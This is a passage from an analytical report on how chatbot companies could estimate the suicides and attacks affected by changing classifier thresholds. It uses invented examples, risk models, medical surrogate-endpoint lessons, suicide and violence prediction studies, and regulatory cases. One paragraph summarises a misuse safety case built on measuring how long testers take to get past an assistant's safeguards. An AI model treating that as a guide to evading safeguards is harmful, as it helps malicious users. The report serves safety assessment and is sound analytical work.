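Kaiser's analysts knew how many infants had received a dose and could see which of them went to hospital. They also had many unvaccinated infants for comparison, since fewer than 13% of the infants in CDC's two main investigations had received the vaccine. A chatbot company knows how many users it has, so it could disclose the missing denominators. But it rarely learns which users have died, and when it changes a rule for everyone at once, it has no unexposed group for comparison.

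In the invented example, about 2,000 of the billion users die by suicide in an average week, and the higher threshold adds between 1 and 100 deaths. If the company ran the maxSPRT on the weekly number of deaths, the limit for an alarm would be about 4.5 for a plan this large.

| Invented example | Expected time to an alarm | Extra deaths by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 extra deaths a week; company learns of every death | 2 weeks | 200 |
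| 100 extra deaths a week; company learns of 1 death in 20 | 8 months | 3,700 |
| 1 extra death a week; company learns of every death | Over 300 years | Over 15,000 |

The second row is probably closer to reality than the first, but it is still optimistic. Companies mostly hear of deaths through lawsuits, the press and police inquiries. A company that depended on such reports could take most of a year to detect an effect of 100 deaths a week. Being able to restore the old threshold within a day would not prevent the deaths that occurred before the company detected the effect.

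All three rows also depend on the company knowing the expected number exactly. If the true figure were 2,100 rather than 2,000, because the user base had grown by 5% or because suicides are more common in spring, the test would raise an alarm within about two weeks even if the new threshold had done nothing. The same would happen if publicity led families to report a larger share of deaths. A holdout group under the old rule would remove this problem. A company that won't withhold a new rule from anyone for long could introduce it country by country, as Google did with its search warning, and use the countries still waiting as the comparison.

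Linking outcomes to the right users would help even more. Analysts can look for illness in the days after a vaccine dose because the dose has a date. Chatbot users generally have no such date, but a user whose score passes 0.8 for the first time does. At the rate assumed earlier for the 1% rollout, about 17 people a week in the band between 0.8 and 0.9 die under the old rule. The company could detect 100 extra deaths a week within days of receiving the records. Detecting one extra death a week would take about three years, provided the company knew the expected number to within a few per cent, compared with more than three centuries if it counted deaths among all users.

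This would require matching the accounts of people who may have been in crisis with official death records. Many accounts have no real name, records can take months to arrive, and users who learned of the matching might stop confiding in the chatbot. An independent body could hold the linked data and return only totals, much as researchers already study hospital records without giving drug companies the patients' names. The company would need to set up the link well before it changed the threshold, because the expected number of deaths is based on those recorded under the old rule.

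## Sixth view: reason from a risk model and state the uncertainty

Data on deaths may take years to accumulate, but a company usually has to decide within weeks whether to move a threshold. Keeping the old threshold is also a decision that depends on some belief about q, the preventable-outcome probability. Risk analysts argue that the company should write this belief down. They would list the steps from a missed case to a severe outcome, estimate a range for each, combine the ranges, and choose by a rule fixed in advance.

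Nuclear engineers have long used this approach for accidents too rare to estimate from past cases. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk estimates for AI will have to rely heavily on expert judgement because there are so few precedents. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses such judgements to estimate the risks of power plants.

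### From a missed case to a severe outcome

Suppose the system's only response to a flagged user is a banner with a helpline number. Missing someone then leads to a preventable death only if three things are true. The person would have died without the banner, the banner would have led them to seek help, and the help would have kept them alive. So

q = d × b × c

| Invented ranges | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
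| d: chance that the person would die that week without the banner | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| b: chance that the banner would lead such a person to seek help | 5% | 50% |
| c: chance that the help would prevent the death | 20% | 100% |
| q | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 100,000 missed cases a week, so this range for q gives between 0.1 and 100 extra severe outcomes a week. The low end is a tenth of what it was in the earlier examples because a banner may do very little.

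Those extremes occur only if all three steps take their lowest or highest values together. To estimate the results in between, analysts draw a random value for each step, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times. A Bayesian network extends the method to steps that influence one another by drawing each value from a range that depends on the earlier draws. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends these networks for harms with several interacting causes, such as a flaw in a model combined with a user's mistake.

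The table below gives the results if values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that b is as likely to be between 5% and 10% as between 25% and 50%. In the last column, a high value for one step always comes with high values for the others.

| Invented example, extra severe outcomes per week | Steps independent | Steps fully linked |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Average | 6.2 | 14 |
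| Middle 90% of results | 0.4 to 22 | 0.14 to 71 |
| Chance of more than 10 | 18% | 33% |
| Chance of more than 50 | 0.5% | 10% |

Both columns use the same ranges for the steps, but linking the steps makes the worst results 20 times as likely. An analyst who assumes independence without checking could badly understate the danger. *The Role of Risk Modeling* describes five levels of analysis, from naming the worst case to drawing a family of curves that show the probability of each level of harm and the confidence in those estimates. The two columns are a simple example of such a family.

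A model also shows which data would help most. When the steps are independent, d accounts for about half of the variance in the logarithm of q. The company could replace the guess about d with a count if it had linked death records. If D people in the band die each week despite the banner, and the banner prevents a share a of the deaths that would otherwise occur, then

deaths prevented = D × a / (1 − a)

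The earlier monitoring example assumed that 17 people a week in this band die under the old rule. If all of them were at risk and saw the banner, and a (b × c in the first table) is between 1% and 50%, the banner prevents between 0.2 and 17 deaths a week. The top of the range falls from 100 to 17 because preventing 100 deaths while 17 still occurred would require the banner to work 85% of the time, which is above the 50% maximum.

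### Where the ranges come from

Most companies lack data on b or c, so they would have to ask clinicians, helpline staff and suicide researchers. One way to do this is a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. For each risk, they estimated how likely each level of harm was over five years, first assuming that organisations carried on as they were, and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Written descriptions of each level helped participants interpret "catastrophic" in the same way.

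A company could use the same design for a threshold change, with the old and new rules as the two scenarios. But experts asked directly for the number of extra deaths would have to guess every step in the chain at once. They can more easily estimate single steps, some of which the company can later measure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* takes the stepwise approach. The 2025 paper first models the harm from cyberattacks without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. It then uses an AI model's results on tests of hacking skill to estimate how AI changes each part of an attack, and samples from a Bayesian network to estimate the total harm. The researchers also compared the human estimates with estimates from language models. This comparison is a useful check on consistency, but the two sets of estimates could agree and both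 be wrong, since language models are trained on much of what experts have written.

Safety cases put such estimates to use in a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets one out for an AI assistant that malicious users might exploit. Testers first measure how much time someone would need to find a way past the safeguards. The developer then estimates the risk in three steps:

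1. Estimate the harm that would occur without the assistant, from the time an attack would take and how willing novices would be to spend it.
2. Estimate the harm with the assistant available, then reduce that figure according to the safeguard tests.
3. Subtract the first result from the second. The difference, which might be in deaths per year, is the assistant's "uplift".

A company comparing two thresholds would calculate the uplift under each and subtract one from the other. The harm without the assistant cancels out, so the company could skip the first step. It would still have to judge how many people would spend the hours needed to get past a filter, which is the hardest part because testers can measure only the hours. The method also fits violence better than suicide, since a person in crisis is usually not trying to defeat a safeguard.

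Experts' ranges are often too narrow. Analysts can test for this by including questions whose answers they already know, such as how many users tapped last year's helpline banner. If only five of an expert's ten 90% ranges contain the true answer, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 600 such tests. The analysts can then widen that expert's ranges or give them less weight.

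The result also depends on how the analysts pool the answers. Suppose half the experts put q at 1 in a million and half at 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, or 50 extra severe outcomes a week, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale gives about three a week. If the two groups are equally likely to be right, the correct expected number is 50, even though no expert would give that estimate.

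Pooling experts' estimates doesn't help much when the experts share a blind spot. Suppose each estimate is typically off by a factor of three for reasons particular to that expert, and all of them are off by a further factor of three in the same direction. Pooling four experts on a logarithmic scale leaves a typical error of about a factor of 3.4, and pooling 100 leaves a factor of 3.0. *The Role of Risk Modeling* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure and too little to more common ones. Experts in the same field read the same news, so they may share this bias.

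Defenders of elicitation reply that a company should recruit people with varied experience, including users who have been through a crisis, and ask some of them to look only for missing steps. This should help, but it can't guarantee a complete list. Before the GPT-4o update, none of OpenAI's required tests measured sycophancy, and a risk model written at the time might well have omitted it too.

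### The price of a false alarm

The higher threshold spares 4 million people a week a banner they didn't need. How good a bargain this is depends on q.

| q | Extra severe outcomes per week | False alarms spared per extra severe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 40 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 40,000 |

Let W be the number of false alarms that the company considers as bad as one severe outcome. For any q in this range, the company should keep the old threshold if W is above 40 million and raise it if W is below 40,000. It needs a better estimate of q only if W is between these two values.

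For a banner, W could easily be above 40 million. If a mistaken banner wastes five seconds of someone's time and does no other harm, 40 million of them add up to about six years, far less than most people who die by suicide would otherwise have had left. The case for the higher threshold then depends on false alarms doing something worse than wasting time, such as discouraging people from confiding in the chatbot. A mistaken police visit is so much more harmful that many people would refuse to accept 40,000 of them to prevent one death. The company would also need a separate estimate of q for police visits.

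### Choosing with a wide range

Suppose the company thinks unnecessary banners drive some people away, so it sets W at 1 million. It can then measure both kinds of loss in the same unit, counting a million false alarms as one severe outcome. The table uses the independent version of the model and the assumption that q is the same throughout the band. It also includes the intermediate threshold of 0.85 from the earlier sweep.

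| Invented example, loss per week | Keep 0.80 | Move to 0.85 | Move to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that 0.90 would avoid | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Extra severe outcomes, average | 0 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Total, average | 4.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Total if q is 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 | 46 | 100 |
| Total if q is 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Under the expected-loss rule, the best option is the one with the lowest average total. That rules out 0.90 and leaves 0.80 and 0.85 almost tied. The company would have wrongly chosen 0.90 if it had used the median of 3.2 extra severe outcomes as its best guess, because 3.2 is less than 4.0. The 0.90 threshold has a 57% chance of being better than 0.80, but it could also be far worse, which the average takes into account. If the steps are fully linked, the average total for 0.85 rises to 7.6, and keeping the old threshold of 0.80 is clearly best.

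A worst-case rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad, and here it favours 0.80 by a wide margin. It requires no probabilities, which is useful when nobody trusts them. But the choice then depends entirely on the top of the range, which is usually the least certain number in the model. And if a false alarm had up to a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a severe outcome, the 4 million extra false alarms could also cause 100 severe outcomes a week. The worst cases would then be about equally bad, so the rule would give little reason to prefer either option.

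Others would choose the option that is easiest to undo. An engineer can restore a threshold within a day, but the loss also depends on how long the company takes to notice the harm:

severe outcomes before reversal = extra outcomes per week × weeks until the company notices and acts

If q is 1 in 1,000, the 3,700 extra deaths estimated earlier could occur before a company that relied on scattered reports noticed the harm. A 1% rollout with linked records would reveal it after about 13 extra deaths. Small effects are harder to detect. Even with linked records, one extra death a week across all users would take three years to notice, and more than 150 people could die in that time. By this rule, the company should keep the old threshold at least until it has monitoring in place. Even then, being able to reverse a change protects people mainly against its largest possible harms.

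Critics object that the model gives false precision, because an average of 6.2 looks like a measurement but comes from three guesses. The objection is fair if the company reports only the average. It is weaker against the model itself, because a company that rejects the arithmetic still has to choose a threshold, and that choice implies a view of q. With W at 1 million, moving to 0.90 makes sense only if the average q is below 1 in 25,000. The company can ask clinicians whether they believe the average is that low, which is a clearer question than whether the change is "low risk" and doesn't require anyone to defend the figure of 6.2.

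### Laws that require an assessment before a change

The European Union and the United Kingdom already require some companies to assess a change before making it. Under Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms and search engines must assess the serious risks of their services at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment must consider the severity and probability of each risk and cover content moderation systems. A new threshold for an existing classifier may not count as a "functionality", so a company might argue that it can wait for the annual assessment.

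The wording of the UK's Online Safety Act fits a threshold change better. Section 9 requires a further assessment "before making any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". A large change to a classifier that screens for illegal content would probably qualify. Neither law requires a numerical forecast or a decision rule.

The best-known test of both laws concerns Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced proceedings on January 26. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s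 Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual assessments covered Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on December 3.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had opened its own case two weeks before the Commission and said it would examine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on October 14, and Ofcom was gathering evidence. It had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

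In March 2026, Ofcom (2026) also told platforms to notify it that they had assessed significant updates before deploying them. On October 6, it opened its first investigation into Meta under the Act, over whether Meta adequately assessed Instagram Instants, a feature for disappearing content, before launching it in May (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*).

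The clearest penalty so far for a poor assessment went to Temu, an online marketplace. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. The Commission checked this with test purchases, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A regulator could check a chatbot company's claims about bad replies in much the same way, but it could not check q that way because preventable deaths are too rare.

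Chatbots are only beginning to come under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the DSA's strictest duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and much of its use involves no web search, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, a change to ChatGPT's self-harm rules might fall outside Article 34.

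### Assessments that follow the decision

Meta loosened its moderation rules in January 2025, before the UK duty took effect. That April, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* for announcing the changes "hastily" and publishing nothing about any earlier study of their effect on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess the new hateful conduct rules and report progress every six months. It also wanted to know whether relying less on automated detection would do more harm in some countries, particularly those in armed conflict, than in others. Meta does not have to follow such recommendations, and an assessment made after a launch can only help the company revise the changes.

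An assessment made beforehand may be no better if it is meant to justify a decision that executives have already made. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British suicide prevention charity, accused Meta of treating safety and compliance as a largely "tick-box undertaking". In a letter to Ofcom, it argued that a proper assessment would have found the risks that Meta was then hurrying to fix. The charge is hard to prove from outside, but some assessments do seem to change little. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risk of scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments, a finding that Meta can still contest.

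A numerical model may make this easier, because a small change to one input can reverse the result. In the invented example, suppose an analyst lowers the top of the range for d from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. Few readers would notice, and few experts could say it was wrong. But the average number of extra severe outcomes at 0.90 falls from 6.2 to 2.4 a week, and raising the threshold now looks better than keeping it.

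Advocates of risk models reply that readers can find and dispute an altered number but can't check a sentence that calls the risk "low". That is true only if the company shows its inputs to someone with no stake in the launch. The company should also set W, the ranges and the decision rule before anyone calculates the result, much as Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Regulators who see the document can demand changes. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* describes an assessment from Snap, the owner of Snapchat, that the regulator felt did not accurately represent the risks. Ofcom compared it with other evidence and gave Snap a final chance to address its concerns before a formal investigation.

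## Do flagged conversations predict deaths and attacks?

Every forecast made before a release relies on a proxy, such as flagged conversations or bad replies. To convert a change in the proxy into a number of deaths or attacks, a company needs q, the preventable-outcome probability. People who favour re-scoring and replay tend to treat fewer bad replies as good evidence that fewer people will be harmed. Advocates of experiments and drug-style monitoring object that similar reasoning by doctors has led to deaths.

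### The CAST trial

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024), by Manyara, Davies and colleagues, cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

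In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, but nobody knew whether this saved lives. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. First, 2,309 patients tried the drugs. In 1,727 of them, a drug suppressed the extra beats, so treatment had worked as measured by the proxy. The researchers then randomly gave these patients a drug or a placebo.

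| Average of ten months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 | 9 |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 | 22 |

Patients on the two drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Patients with extra beats were at higher risk, but suppressing the beats with these drugs raised that risk further.

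CAST shows only that a sensible proxy can mislead. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied even the trial's medical conclusion to patients unlike those it studied. Blood pressure, by contrast, is a well-supported proxy. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure went with proportionally larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths.

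### When a surrogate is valid

A valid surrogate must meet two conditions. People with worse values of the surrogate must have worse outcomes (an individual-level association), and treatments that improve the surrogate more must also improve the outcome more (a trial-level association). Extra heartbeats met the first condition but not the second.

For a chatbot, the first test asks whether users with flagged conversations die more often than other users. The second asks whether rule changes that prevent more bad replies also prevent more deaths. Researchers check the second by fitting a line across many trials:

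effect on the outcome = α + β × effect on the surrogate

If the trials lie close to the line, researchers can predict the effect on the outcome from a new trial that measures only the surrogate. The line also gives the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would reliably predict any benefit.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition in 1989, which *Informed decision-making* sets out. In simplified form, it is

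P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received should not improve our prediction of their risk. This requires the treatment to affect deaths only through the surrogate. A new safety rule would fail this condition if it reduced bad replies but also discouraged some people from seeking help.

A surrogate can also fail because something else causes both it and the outcome (University of Washington slides). People in a severe crisis may have longer conversations, and longer conversations produce more bad replies. Bad replies and deaths would then be correlated even if the replies caused none of the deaths.

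Many surrogates perform poorly even in cancer research, where scientists have studied them closely. Manyara and colleagues cite a review that compared treatment effects across trials. In that review, 52% of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with overall survival, and only 23% reached 0.85. A surrogate that works for one disease or drug may fail for another, so evidence from a telephone helpline might not apply to a chatbot's banner.

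No AI company appears to have published the data needed for the second test. Each point on the line would require a controlled experiment on a rule change, large enough to measure the effect on deaths, and proxies are meant to make such experiments unnecessary.

Defenders of proxies can fairly argue that some responses are dangerous in themselves, and that a company doesn't need a trial to justify preventing them. This is a good reason to think that preventing them reduces harm, but it gives little indication of how much. A company needs to know how much when it sets a threshold, because missing fewer cases means raising more false alarms.

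### How well researchers can predict suicide

Clinical researchers have tested for decades whether medical records, rather than conversations, can predict which people will harm themselves or die by suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the algorithms classed 45% of those who later died by suicide as high risk, along with 5% of those who did not.

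The ratio between those two shares is the positive likelihood ratio, which shows how much a flag raises the odds of the outcome:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The pooled ratio for suicide was 9.9. About 0.7% of the patients in these studies died by suicide within a year, compared with about 6% of flagged patients. In a general population where 0.01% die by suicide in a year, a ratio of 10 would mean that only 0.1% of flagged people do.

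Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. For people treated in hospital for self-harm, they recommend assessing every patient's needs and offering all of them effective aftercare. The evidence is also weak, since only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

A chatbot classifier, by contrast, detects what someone has written. In the invented example, its 90% sensitivity means it catches 90% of people in acute-risk conversations. It could still miss most of the people who die, because many may never mention their thoughts to a chatbot. But someone who writes about a plan this week may be in much more immediate danger than someone whose medical history looks worrying.

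### The deaths that would happen anyway

IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives the World Health Organization's estimate for 2021 as 727,000 suicides, or 8.9 per 100,000 people after adjusting for age. At about 9 per 100,000, a group as large as ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have

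1.2 billion × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 suicides a year, or about 2,100 a week

whatever the product did. The true rate among users may differ, since they don't have the same ages or nationalities as the world's population.

If the deaths are independent, the weekly number has a standard deviation of about √2,100, or 46. A rule that changed the total by 1% would add or prevent about 21 deaths a week, less than half the standard deviation.

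| 1.2 billion users | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | A 1% effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2,100 | 46 | 21 |
| One year | 108,000 | 329 | 1,080 |

Over a year, the effect is 3.3 standard deviations, so it could be detected with complete records. But as with monitoring after release, the company would need an accurate expected number. Here it would have to be accurate to well within 1%, and the WHO's estimate of the global rate fell by about 1% between 2019 and 2021. A randomised trial on all users would avoid this problem but would need about three years for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

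Complete records don't exist for most of the world. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, 86 of 183 member states have death registration good enough to estimate suicide rates directly. The other 97 account for about 61% of suicides. Officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. A company could start with the 49 high-income countries that have good records, since nearly all suicides in high-income countries occur there.

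### What the background rate implies for q

The same calculation limits how dangerous a flagged conversation can be on average. OpenAI's 2025 prevalence estimate implies that roughly 1.8 million users a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and there can't be more deaths among them than among all users.

| Share of all users' suicides that occur in this group | Deaths a week | Average weekly risk in the group |
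|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 31 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 10% | 210 | 1 in 8,700 |
| 50% | 1,040 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100% | 2,100 | 1 in 870 |

The first row corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10, as in the clinical studies. The true share is probably higher, because these users have written about suicide that week. Even in the last row, only 1 in 870 of them would die during the week. A flagged conversation may therefore be a strong sign of raised risk but a very poor predictor of whether a particular person will die.

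These limits make the highest values of q hard to believe. Suppose everyone in the group already sees a banner that prevents half of the deaths that would otherwise occur. For q to average 1 in 1,000, the top of the earlier range, the group would have to account for nearly 90% of suicides among all users. If the group instead accounted for 10% of suicides and the banner prevented 10% of the deaths, q would be about 1 in 78,000.

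This argument applies to the average, so q could be higher for a small group in extreme danger or for an intervention stronger than a banner.

### Studies of chatbot users

The recent studies below begin to connect chatbot use with health, but they don't link a classifier's scores to later deaths. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. The records contained more than ten million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025, according to PsyPost. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

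That is about 1 patient in 1,400, but it isn't a rate of harm, because staff could record only the chatbot use they knew about, and some of the 38 patients might have become more ill anyway. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, similarly concludes that reports of psychosis can suggest how a chatbot might make delusions worse but can't establish that it does.

Chat logs give more detail about fewer people. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a Stanford-led study of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. A sample this small can show what harmful conversations look like, but not how much higher the risk of death is for flagged users.

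A much larger survey found no sign of harm on average. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used statistical adjustment to imitate a randomised trial among American adults. People who used generative AI several times a week or more scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale at follow-up than less frequent users (95% interval 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher). Only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants returned for follow-up.

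The result makes a large average effect unlikely, but it can't rule out severe harm to a few people. If AI use raised the depression score of 1 user in 1,000 by ten points, the average would rise by only 0.01 points. Perlis and colleagues say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people.

Researchers may also need a better predictor than one alarming message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that danger tends to build over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single point. A company that has linked its conversation records to outcomes could test whether a user's pattern over a month predicts harm better than their highest single score.

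### Linking conversations to outcomes

Health researchers already make this kind of link. Several studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed joined American health records to death records, in one case for more than 4.5 million records. Others used national registers in Denmark and Sweden. For a chatbot, the company holds the scores, registries hold the causes of death, and hospitals hold records of non-fatal self-harm.

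Privacy law makes it difficult to join these records but doesn't forbid it everywhere. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of health data but allows it with explicit consent, or for scientific research under a law that provides safeguards. The regulation doesn't cover people who have died, but finding them would mean checking the details of living users too. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, generally doesn't apply to what people tell a consumer chatbot. Researchers can apply to match people against the National Death Index, but only for statistical purposes in medical and health research, so a company would have difficulty using it to monitor its product routinely.

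The simplest legal way to link users' conversations to their medical records is to ask for their consent. If a million users agreed, only about 90 of them would die by suicide in a year at the global rate. But Spittal and colleagues use a yearly rate of 1.5% for self-harm in the general population, which would give about 15,000 cases. If half the volunteers were under each rule, researchers could probably detect a change of about 5% in self-harm with a year of data.

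Self-harm would still be a surrogate for death, though a much closer one than a flagged message. As with WildChat, many of the people in the most danger may not volunteer.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral threshold

Attacks are even harder to study than suicides. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained how the company had handled the account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who killed eight people that month (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning".

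OpenAI had adopted its current, more flexible criteria in the months before the letter. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

This shows that the old criteria missed at least one future attacker. It can't show how many harmless people the new criteria will send to the police, or how many attacks they will prevent. The number prevented is

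extra referrals × share who would otherwise attack × chance that the police prevent the attack

The two sets of criteria below would both have referred the Tumbler Ridge account.

| Invented example, per year | Criteria A | Criteria B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra accounts referred | 500 | 20,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that the police prevent each attack | 50% | 10% |
| Attacks prevented | 2.5 | 0.1 |
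| Harmless people referred per attack prevented | About 200 | About 200,000 |

We can learn little from one case, even about sensitivity. Criteria that catch only 5% of future attackers would have a 5% chance of catching any given one, so a single success rules out only sensitivities below about 5%. The test also wasn't fair, because OpenAI already knew what the user had done.

We also don't know what the police would have done with a referral. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that police had previous contacts with the attacker over mental health. A report from OpenAI might have given officers the information they were missing or added little to what they knew.

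The Canadian government asked OpenAI for a review that could partly answer this question. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister wanted the company to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider referring it to the national police. This review would be equivalent to a threshold sweep and would show how many more accounts the new criteria select. Since OpenAI had not referred those users at the time, later police records could also show how many became violent without a referral. That number would probably be too small for a precise estimate, but it would help distinguish criteria A from criteria B.

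### How well researchers can predict attacks

Threat assessment teams try to judge whether someone who has made a threat will carry it out. They pay close attention to what *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* calls leakage, which means telling a third party about an intention to harm someone. The best outcome data come from schools.

| School threat cases | Number of cases | Attack attempted or carried out | Serious injury |
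|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 14,126 | 10.9% | 38 cases, or 1 in 370 |
| Five US states | About 2,340 | 10% | 7 cases, or about 1 in 330 |
| Virginia | 844 | 2.5% | – |

The Florida figures come from *Student attacks following school threat assessment*, and the five-state figures from a summary by CNA (2026), a research organisation. CNA also cites a study of 621 cases in which 17% led to an attempt, seven times the Virginia rate. These estimates differ too much for a chatbot company to rely on any one of them. In all of these cases, a school had also assessed the threat and could step in, so the outcomes might have been worse otherwise.

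OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if they carried the Florida risk of serious injury, about one every six months would lead to a serious injury. The referrals may well be more dangerous than a typical school threat, since reviewers have already selected them. Human judgement helped a good deal in Virginia, where threats that school teams had judged serious were 36 times as likely to lead to an attempt as other threats, according to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*. But that ratio is based on only about 21 attempts, and raters agreed on whether a threat was serious only 70% of the time.

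Formal tools for predicting violence perform moderately well among people at high risk. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure hospitals. When comparing a person who later committed a violent offence with one who didn't, the four tools with enough data ranked the first person as higher risk 64% to 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. In the few studies that reported the outcome for people rated high-risk, 30% to 74% of them later offended violently.

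Those shares look useful because violence is fairly common in this group, with about 12% reconvicted of a violent offence within two years. The highest sensitivity in any study was 80%, and the highest specificity was 85%. If one tool achieved both, and 1 in 10,000 users would commit an attack, only about 1 in 1,900 of the users it flagged would be a future attacker. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

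Research on attackers alone can't solve this problem. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* compares 165 planned attacks and finds that leakage was much more common in the ones that were averted. This fits the idea that reporting threats saves lives, although plots that leak are also more likely to be discovered. But the study included no harmless people who had said similar things. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* points out that many people show the patterns associated with mass shooters, and only a tiny fraction carry out an attack.

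OpenAI holds the conversations needed for that comparison, the police and courts hold many of the outcomes, and outsiders can't easily get either. British Columbia's attorney general said in September 2026 that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province has sued the company in California. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), law professor Michael Geist argues for greater openness rather than more referrals to police. Without releasing anyone's messages, OpenAI could publish how many accounts its reviewers considered, how many they referred, and how many people in each group the police later linked to violence.

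## Do people behave the same once the rule has changed?

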